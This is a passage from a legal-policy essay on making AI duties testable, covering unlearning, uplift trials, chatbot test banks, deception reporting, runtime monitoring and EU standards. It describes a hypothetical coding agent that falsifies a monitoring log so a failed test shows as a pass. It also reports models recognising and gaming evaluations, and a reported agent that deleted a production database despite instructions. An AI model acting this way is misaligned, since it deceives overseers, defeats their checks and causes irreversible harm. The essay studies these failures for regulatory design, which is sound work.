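In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). If a statute set the limit at twice the success rate, a model could pass if the statute specified laboratory work and fail if it specified planning at a computer. Both kinds of task matter to an attacker, so a statute should probably include both.

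The wording "no significant help" would also be dangerous, because a statistician would take it to mean that a trial had not detected any. Small trials can miss real effects, so a developer that preferred not to find any help could recruit fewer people. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

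The statute should therefore specify who has to prove what. For the core tasks, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the limit were 2, the data could not show either that the model exceeds it or that the model stays below it, so the side with the burden of proof would lose, whether that was the regulator or the developer. With a limit of 3, the developer would win either way.

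Human trials are also slow. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. If a help clause relied on human trials, the results would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Models have improved greatly since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so more skilled users could probably have got more help from the models.

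Compliance also depends on what counts as "other sources." If rival models count, the first company to release a dangerous model could violate the clause while a second company with an equally capable model complied, because its users gained nothing new. If only books and websites count, both would violate it. The state laws on catastrophic risk have a similar ambiguity, because they exclude information already public in a similar form.

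### Why a capability is harder to remove than data

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning suits privacy law much better than safety. A person's record is an identifiable item in the training data. General knowledge is spread over many documents, so the data responsible for it are harder to identify. They are hardest to identify for a capability, which arises when a model combines several kinds of knowledge, none of which has to be dangerous.

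Their main concern is that a model could rebuild a capability that a developer has removed. A model that has lost a particular way to break into computers might work it out again from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with chemistry. A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but the formulas of some toxic molecules can be derived from secondary-school chemistry, which few people would want a model to lack.

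This argument is largely theoretical, and the filtering experiments are some evidence against it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models retained plenty of ordinary biology knowledge and still scored at chance on the cloze test. However, that test mostly measures recall of specific facts, which are hard to deduce, and small models are poor at long chains of reasoning. Today's strongest models are much better at planning and science, so they are more likely to fill gaps in their knowledge. No published experiment of this kind has used a model that capable.

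The second part of the argument is that much of the knowledge has good uses. Vaccine researchers need virology, and people who defend computer networks need to know how attackers get in. Li and colleagues' method preserved the model's knowledge of college biology but badly damaged its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. According to Barez and colleagues, removal may also weaken other safeguards, since a model without knowledge of a hazard may fail to detect it in a request.

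Developers could inconvenience legitimate users less by making two versions of a model. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model that can look up sensitive facts in a separate database, but only for trusted users. A statute would need an exception to allow either arrangement, because the clause as written forbids the ability no matter who has access to it.

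Bogen and colleagues add that the danger depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose a user has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand one step. The model explains a single chemical reaction, which is harmless information in itself, and the user can now make the molecule. The model would still have passed the data, score and recovery clauses. They also mention drug discovery systems, which are meant to make it easier to find new molecules, so the reduced need for expertise is both their benefit and their risk.

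They conclude that no method will produce a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing. They compare general-purpose models to personal computers, which people can also use for fraud. A single-purpose device such as a toaster is safer but much less useful.

### The case for a stated budget

These objections defeat a clause that demands complete removal, since no developer could prove that it had complied. They are weaker against a clause that demands only a specified level of resistance to recovery. Safes are similarly rated by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar with specified tools.

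Such a clause might read, with invented numbers: "An independent tester who spends up to $100,000, uses up to 300 million tokens of text and works for up to 30 days shall not be able to raise the model's score above 35 per cent on an unpublished biology test." This is a rule in Kaplow's sense. A developer can test a model against it before release, and a court does not have to decide what "remove" means. It would also give developers a reason to filter their training data, because safeguards added after training would probably fail the test.

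The requirement could be worthwhile even though a rich government could get round it. It would be aimed at people with little money and no laboratory team, who might give up if they needed an extra $100,000 and expert help. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge developers by whether their efforts were reasonable. If they do, a stated budget would let developers know in advance how much is enough.

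The drafters would have to choose between two meanings of the clause. If it concerns what anyone *could* do, one successful attempt within the budget proves a violation, but a developer cannot prove compliance by pointing to failed attempts, however many there are. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks show only a minimum of what an attacker might achieve. If the clause concerns what the appointed tester *did*, a developer that passes the test has a safe harbour and stays within the law even if someone later finds a better attack. The second meaning is easier to enforce and gives developers more certainty, but it protects the public only if the testers are good.

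A budget can also suddenly become meaningless if somebody publishes the text an attacker needs, because the largest cost then disappears. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the law would need to include a margin for this, and the regulator would have to revise the figures for new models.

The test should also stay secret. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from the same papers that Li and colleagues used to write the biology questions. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company could use a published test in the same way to remove what the regulator measures and little else. The 122 unpublished questions show that testers can keep some questions secret.

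A clause requiring removal would do little if other downloadable models had the same capability, because an attacker would use one of those instead. It therefore makes more sense to require removal from every developer whose open-weight models reach a certain level than from a single company.

### What carries over from erasure

As with erasure, a filter on the outputs should not satisfy a statute that requires removal, and inspectors would need the training records as well as the finished model.

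However, removing data can be the duty itself for erasure, while for dangerous capabilities it is only a means of protecting the public. A company that retrains its model without Alice's record has unlearned that record, even if the new model can still guess facts about her. But a developer that leaves every dangerous document out of training has not made the public safer if the model can work out their contents. A model trained on all of those documents may be acceptable if nobody can use it to do harm.

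Differential privacy does not work for capabilities either, because its guarantee weakens as the number of records grows. The collection behind the WMDP biology questions has 24,453 documents. Even with a strict ε of 0.1 for each document, the combined ε would be about 2,445, which guarantees nothing. The method works for privacy because a useful model hardly depends on any one person's data, but a model's knowledge of virology depends heavily on the virology texts it was trained on.

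Timing is the other main difference. Requests for erasure usually arrive after training, because people change their minds about data they have already supplied. A legislature can identify biological weapons as a concern before anyone trains the model, and the evidence favours acting then. A law could require developers to filter the data and pass a recovery test before release, which they have partly shown they can do. If it instead ordered them to "remove" the capability from a finished model, most would have to delete the model and start again, as the FTC required of Everalbum.

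## Can duties about model behaviour and alignment be tested?

A law can also regulate how a model behaves, whatever it is capable of. An inspector can then ask the model questions and count the bad answers. China checks public chatbots this way. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's committee on cybersecurity standards, set out the test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) made it a national standard from 1 November 2025, with the same figures:

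| What the test checks | Size of the question bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

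The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, gender discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. A model that refused every question would do well on the first two tests but fail the third. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid these subjects.

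The first test measures performance on the question bank quite precisely. A model that answers 88 per cent of the bank acceptably has at most about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the 90 per cent pass mark on a draw of 1,000 questions, while one that answers 92 per cent acceptably will almost always pass.

However, a single percentage can hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions needs to include only 50 on promoting terrorism. A model that got all 50 wrong would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

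Companies also write their own question banks and procedures for recognising risky answers, so the same score can mean different things at different companies. Under TC260's version, a company may carry out the whole assessment itself if the people responsible sign the report. The 2025 standard suggests improving a model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it. If those questions overlap with those in the official test, a high score may show only that the model has learned the test questions.

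Some of the terms still need judgement, such as content that harms "the national image". In one place the newer standard is less exact than the old TC260 one, which told companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 text replaces these numbers with "many times" and lets each company set the threshold. The standard's translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

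### "Unbiased AI" in US government contracts

The US government has tried to regulate the political slant of the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies how to apply them. The first principle requires language models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

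OMB set no pass mark for compliance with the principles. Agencies must ask the seller for documents, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable use policy, and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request one speech in favour of higher taxes and another against, then compare them. Somebody would have to choose the topics, decide which requests mirror each other, and set a limit on how much more persuasive one speech may be than the other, because OMB doesn't specify any of these.

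The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, turned the principles into a contract clause and changed the wording twice in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to follow the principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped that qualification and would have required contractors to ensure compliance. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies raised objections, including to the principles.

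The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that a formal rulemaking will follow.

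The government may still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. A contractor could therefore make every reasonable effort and still lose the work. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its tests. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, as it does in capability testing, but hiding the pass mark or the scoring method does not, because without them a developer cannot find out what the government requires.

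### Deception as a reportable incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases of model deception to the state, though it does not forbid models to deceive. The duty applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It covers only deception that occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

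One incident is enough to trigger the duty, so the law needs no sample size or pass mark, but applying it still takes a lot of judgement. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and uses a log to monitor the agent. The agent edits the log so that a failed test appears as a pass. The law does not specify whether a "deceptive technique" requires anything like an intention to deceive, so it could be unclear whether this edit counts as one. If the program is a shopping app, the developer could also reasonably conclude that the incident does not increase the risk of catastrophe, and report nothing.

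The exception for evaluations makes sense, because developers who had to report every deception they provoked would have a reason to test less. But it also excludes the controlled experiments in which deception is easiest to prove. A larger limitation is that developers can report only the deception they notice, so any that successfully fools them goes unreported.

### How many tests are enough?

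Suppose a legislature instead set a maximum failure rate and required that a model give a certain kind of harmful answer less than once in a million requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Then pn is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so

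p ≈ 3/n

Any failure rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one failure. The last column of the table assumes a service that handles a billion requests a day and fails at the highest rate consistent with the test results.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
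| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the model meets the limit. If one test failed, the upper bound on the failure rate from n tests would rise to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need 4.7 million tests. A popular service that met the limit could still fail a thousand times a day. The test results would also apply only to the version tested, so an updated model would need new tests.

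Testing also requires grading the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 answers, three million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. A grader that misses failures is worse, because it can record a failed test as a pass.

The calculation is valid only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. China's test questions aren't a random sample, because companies choose them to cover known risks. A model that fails 10 per cent of them will probably fail far less often in ordinary use, but the test can't show how much less often.

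Attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Three million random tests would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. An attacker who finds one by searching can use it every day and publish it for others. The failure rate among random prompts would still be one in a billion, but the public could learn almost nothing about its safety from that rate.

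The assumption also fails if a model can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it suspected a test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the share t of tests that it recognises, and otherwise fails at its normal rate f. The tester then observes a failure rate of

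(1 − t) × f

If a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, but fails once in 100 ordinary requests, the tester sees one failure in 10,000 tests. More tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to the true failure rate, because the tester doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises. Replaying real requests would make tests harder to recognise, though for a chatbot this means using people's private conversations.

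### Monitoring a sequence of actions

A regulator could also require developers to monitor models in use, which avoids the need for a representative sample. Some duties concern a whole sequence of events, so a monitor that looks at one answer at a time cannot check them. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example of an AI agent that must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. They write such requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The invoice rule becomes

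always (invoiced → eventually paid)

The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". A language model reads the record of what the agent did and labels each event. An algorithm then works through the labels and keeps track of what the agent still has to do:

| Event | Label | Still required |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier emails an invoice | invoiced | a payment |
| The agent books a meeting room | none | a payment |
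| The agent transfers the money | paid | nothing, until the next invoice |

If an agent must eventually pay and the record ends before it does, the agent has neither kept the rule nor broken it, because it could still pay later. No finite record can prove a violation of such a rule, so a legislature that wants an enforceable duty has to add a deadline, such as 30 days. A ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation does not have this problem, because an agent breaks it at an identifiable moment.

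This method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor could apply it to a log without seeing the model. Alamdari and colleagues compared it with asking a language model to judge the whole record. The language-model judges became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When the models only labelled events and the algorithm did the rest, even small models matched or beat the strongest judges. A second version, which predicted violations and intervened to prevent them, significantly reduced violations by AI agents and largely preserved their task performance.

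The researchers proved that the algorithm is correct under certain conditions, but a wrong label can still produce a wrong result. If a model labels 99 per cent of events correctly and its errors are independent, a record of 500 events will contain about five wrong labels on average, and the chance of having none is under 1 per cent. One such error could record an unpaid invoice as paid. As with statutes written as code, the logic is exact and disputes will arise over the inputs. People could easily disagree, for example, about whether an invoice is "valid".

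Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that checks an agent's output against many plain-language questions at once, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each. On one specialised chip, it checked 1,000 questions against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds. A version with further training beat GPT-5.4 on an artificial test of 52 criteria drawn from five regulations. Pitis and colleagues suggest their model could supply the labels for temporal logic.

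A separate monitor is useful even when developers can write rules into an agent's instructions, because the agent may not follow them. In April 2026, a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions against destructive operations.

The training labels Pitis and colleagues used came from other AI models and agreed with a majority of human reviewers on 88 per cent of the 69 examples that could be scored. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a regulator should not treat each verdict as a finding of fact. A person must also be able to answer the questions from the record. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" meets this requirement, but a question about compliance with all relevant securities regulations does not. Someone must first break the broad duty into narrow questions, and Pitis and colleagues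 leave a general method for doing so to future work.

### Aligned with what?

People who want AI to be safe often want models to be *aligned*, which is broader than complying with a list of rules. Alignment can mean that a model follows instructions, does what people intend, acts on good values or obeys the law. The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew distinctions of this kind in 2020.

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent, "Get the tenants out of flat 3 by Friday." The landlord wants to repair a leaking pipe, one tenant has a newborn, and the law requires a month's notice to end a tenancy.

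| Aligned with… | What the agent might do | What an inspector would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | Press the tenants to leave by Friday | What the landlord typed |
| intentions | Offer them a hotel during the repairs | What the landlord wanted |
| values | Ask whether the plumber can work around the family | Whose values count, and how to weigh them |
| the law | Refuse to evict anyone by Friday | What housing law permits |

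An inspector can most easily check whether the system follows the landlord's instructions, but this is a poor definition of safety because it permits anything the landlord asks for. Following the landlord's intentions is closer to what most users want, but the evidence depends partly on what the landlord was thinking, and this definition gives no protection if the landlord intends harm. A definition based on values raises the question of who chooses them. Using the law would settle this, since legislatures and courts have already chosen, but legal terms are often as open as "necessary" in the GDPR, and much bad behaviour is legal.

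A statute that said only "models shall be aligned" would therefore leave whoever enforced it to decide what counts as aligned. Developers have started to decide this themselves.

### Contradictions in a published specification

OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, both of which describe how the company's models should behave. An inspector could test a model against these documents, provided that the model can follow all the rules in a document at once. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in the *Model Spec*.

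The researchers split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a description of what the model must then do. Two rules are inconsistent if both can apply in a situation where no response satisfies both. The Model Spec ranks its sections in five levels of authority, and a higher-level rule prevails over a lower one, so the researchers compared only rules at the same level. Checking every pair would still have taken too long because 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so they grouped related rules and asked a language model to search each group for conflicts. For each conflict it reported, the language model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the document's own examples and exceptions did not resolve it.

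The system reported 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user pastes in code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. One rule bars the model from changing anything the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use "should typically be executable". The model can't fix the error without breaking the first rule or leave it without breaking the second.

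A lawyer might fairly answer that "typically" allows exceptions and that this is one. That answer also shows why Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English, since words such as "typically" and "should" tend to lose their force when translated into logic. But if "typically" excuses the model whenever another rule conflicts, an inspector could rarely prove a violation.

Five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, but there may be more, because the method cannot show that it has found them all. OpenAI's developers responded well to the report and began discussing the problems internally. Even a specification without contradictions could describe bad behaviour. OpenAI also notes that its models' behaviour may differ from the Model Spec, so an inspector would still have to test the model.

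### Is alignment undecidable?

Some researchers argue that no test of alignment could be complete, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to alignment if alignment is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

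The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever send a harmful message.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program, Q, which runs P with its output hidden and sends a harmful message if P ever finishes.
3. Q is harmful if P finishes and harmless if P runs forever, so the checker's verdict on Q reveals whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist.

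The proof is correct, but its relevance to law is limited. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program, while a regulator has to decide only about the models that developers submit. A law could require developers to prove that a model is safe and bar any model submitted without a proof. This rule would be over-inclusive, because it would bar some safe models, but enforcing it would not require solving the halting problem.

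No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, but particular programs can be proved to be, and the proof for randomised response takes only a few lines. Gabriel Melo and colleagues suggested a similar approach to alignment. In 2025 they used Rice's theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, and proposed building AI systems from components already proved to be aligned and requiring that the systems always stop after a finite number of steps.

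A language model that can read and write only a limited number of tokens always stops, so a tester could in principle try every prompt. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens. This obstacle is unrelated to Rice's theorem. An agent that can run other programs without a time limit is closer to the theorem's assumptions, though a law could limit how long it runs.

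Rice's theorem also assumes that someone has defined the property exactly. "Never sends a payment above $10,000 without authorisation" is nearly exact enough, and a developer could enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the bank. Nobody has an equally exact definition of acting on good values, so a developer asked to prove that a model does so would have no exact statement to prove.

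## Who should fix the definition, and how binding should it be?

A legislature that wants an exact definition can write it or leave the job to a regulator, a standards body, the regulated companies or the courts. The choice affects how quickly someone can correct a mistake and who bears the consequences in the meantime.

| Where the definition sits | Who can change it | How fast | Who bears the cost of an error |
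|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Three years for the EU's AI Act, eight months for its 2026 amendments | The public if it is too lax, companies if it is too strict |
| Regulator's guidance | The regulator | Months if the regulator acts, but the EU's 2014 opinion on anonymisation got no draft replacement until 2026 | An organisation that followed it, because a court may disagree |
| Technical standard | The standards body | Six years on average for a European standard | People harmed by systems that meet it, until an authority proves there is a problem |
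| Company's own document | The company | As fast as the company likes | The public |
| Court judgment | A later or higher court | Years, and only if someone sues | The losing party, which learns what the law required after it has acted |

The amendments to the AI Act moved quickly because the duties they postponed would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and they took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission estimates that standards take six years on average to develop. In October 2026 it proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four years (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

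### How harmonised standards work

The AI Act places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. It describes these duties broadly. For example, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". EU product laws have worked this way since 1985: the legislature sets essential requirements, and *harmonised standards* supply the technical detail. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

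1. The Commission requests a standard. For high-risk AI it has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft it in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft.
3. The Commission reviews the result. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
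4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a system that meets the standard has a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply. Following the standard is optional, and a company may show in another way that it meets the law.

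Under Article 40, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company that meets a standard on data quality would still have to show that its system is accurate. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a published standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

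### One standard by late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the harmonised standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, but doesn't settle what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

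The Commission had considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve the same purpose. It decided the standard was unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk differed from the AI Act's.

The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but it carries no presumption of conformity. The code also leaves some of its content for companies to decide. For example, the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must allocate four kinds of responsibility for managing risk and describe the allocation in their own frameworks.

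The missing standards were one reason for postponing the law. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission had proposed linking the start dates to the readiness of the standards. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the EU's data protection bodies warned against making core duties depend too heavily on whether the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text uses fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. Linking the dates to the standards would have been worse, because companies help draft the standards and could have delayed their own duties by drafting slowly.

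To speed up their work, the standards bodies also decided in October 2025 that they can publish a draft without the usual final vote if it wins enough support in its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. A consumer group could therefore point out a real flaw and see no change in the version that first creates the presumption. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the bodies also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. That probably favours organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting.

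### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) that corporations are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors, including rules on preventing violations of fundamental rights. It adds in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that harmonised standards had previously dealt with matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys.

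A laboratory can measure how much of a chemical a toy releases, and toxicologists can advise on a safe amount. But measures of fairness can conflict, as in the hiring example, and no measurement can determine which one the law should use, so drafters who adopt one in a standard are deciding whose errors count.

It isn't clear how far companies dominate the committee. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports the group's count that 55 per cent of 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A self-employed consultant might be counted as either a consultancy or an "independent". Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's membership list does not give people's employers.

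In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that this work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards. Anyone can comment on a draft, and the EU helps pay for consumer groups and trade unions to take part. The EU's Court of Justice has added some safeguards. In 2016 it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission interprets the 2024 ruling as covering only standards it has referenced in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can stay private.

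The European Ombudsman largely accepted the Commission's case. In a decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

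This is a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises the drafters, but a weaker one to the complaint about rights, because the Commission also says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if that content fits the law. Many different levels of accuracy could fit a law that requires only an "appropriate" level.

The draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. Each company therefore decides alone how much risk the public should bear, with even less outside scrutiny than if a committee of engineers decided.

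It would be better for the legislature or a regulator to set the tolerance and for the standards body to work out how to measure it. The Commission can write its own technical requirements, called *common specifications*, if the standards prove inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI, but said it would reconsider if finished standards fell short.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

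Official guidance can help people evaluate a technical guarantee without creating a legal duty. NIST Special Publication 800-226, Near and colleagues' guidelines on differential privacy, explains what ε means, why a buyer should check what a guarantee covers, and which common mistakes weaken the protection in practice. It does not set a maximum ε, and a company that ignores it breaks no law.

Guidance like NIST's suits a subject on which experts still disagree about the right numbers. NIST can revise its advice without making anyone's product illegal, and a hospital can use it to question a vendor. But following all of it would not guarantee the hospital a defence in court. Other officials can also disregard it. In 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, banned two of its other agencies from adding noise to their statistics.

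### Mandate, safe harbour or presumption

Lawmakers can give a definition legal force by making it compulsory, treating it as a safe harbour, or letting it create a presumption that the other side can rebut. These options differ most clearly when a developer meets the definition and its product still causes harm.

Suppose a law requires software that looks for tumours in chest scans to be accurate. The official test allows it to miss at most 2 per cent of the tumours in a set of sample scans. One developer's product misses 1 per cent and passes. A hospital then uses it with older scanners, whose scans were not in the sample. There it misses 10 per cent, and several patients go untreated.

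| Legal effect of the test | Developer that passed, after the harm | Developer of an accurate product that never took the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Has obeyed the rule, so any penalty must come from another law | Has broken the law |
| Safe harbour | Safe from penalties under this law, even if the regulator proves the product was inaccurate | May comply in another way |
| Rebuttable presumption | Counts as compliant until the regulator proves the product was inaccurate | May comply in another way, but without the presumption |

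(Whether the patients could claim compensation is a separate question of liability law.)

How binding a test should be depends on how it relates to the duty. If passing the test is necessary for compliance, lawmakers can reasonably make it compulsory, because anyone who fails it would be breaking the law anyway. Cohen and Nissim's condition on singling out could be made compulsory for this reason. A safe harbour needs a test that is close to sufficient for compliance, such as the FERPA model once someone has chosen ε. A test that provides only evidence of compliance is best suited to a presumption. The tumour test is an example, since no sample can include every hospital's equipment.

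HIPAA's list of identifiers falls between a safe harbour and a presumption, because a hospital that removes every identifier on the list still loses protection if it actually knows that the remaining data could identify someone.

A presumption is useful only if somebody can rebut it. In the example, the regulator would need the hospital's records and people who could analyse them. If it lacked either, it would have to accept every product that passed, and the presumption would work like a safe harbour.

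### A test that only compliant developers want to take

Legal protection also gives developers a reason to gamble. A developer that knows its product is unsafe may still take the test and hope to pass by luck if the product could be very profitable. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* how to design a test so that only compliant developers gain by taking it.

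In their model, the regulator can observe what a product does but cannot inspect how it works. A developer pays a fee C to enter the market. It then receives a licence that lets it earn between zero and a maximum R, depending on the test results. The design has to meet two conditions:

- A non-compliant developer can't expect to earn more than C, whichever licence it chooses.
- Every compliant developer can find a licence from which it expects to earn more than C.

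If the test is pass-or-fail and only a developer that passes may earn R, a non-compliant developer expects R times its chance of passing. The first condition then becomes

chance that a non-compliant developer passes ≤ C / R

Singh and colleagues used a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250 in one experiment, which gives a limit of 6 per cent. Real products may need a much stricter test. If the fee is $1 million and a licence is worth $500 million, the limit is 0.2 per cent. If the regulator instead used the 5 per cent error rate common in scientific research, an unsafe developer that paid the $1 million fee could expect to receive $25 million on average.

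A higher fee would allow a less strict test, but it would also keep out small developers with safe products. The calculation also assumes that the developer pays the fee for each attempt. A company that can rehearse the official questions privately, or writes them itself, can raise its chance of passing without making the product safer.

The second condition causes trouble for laws that set several separate thresholds. Suppose a face recognition system must be more than 75 per cent accurate for men and for women:

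| | Men | Women | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | No |
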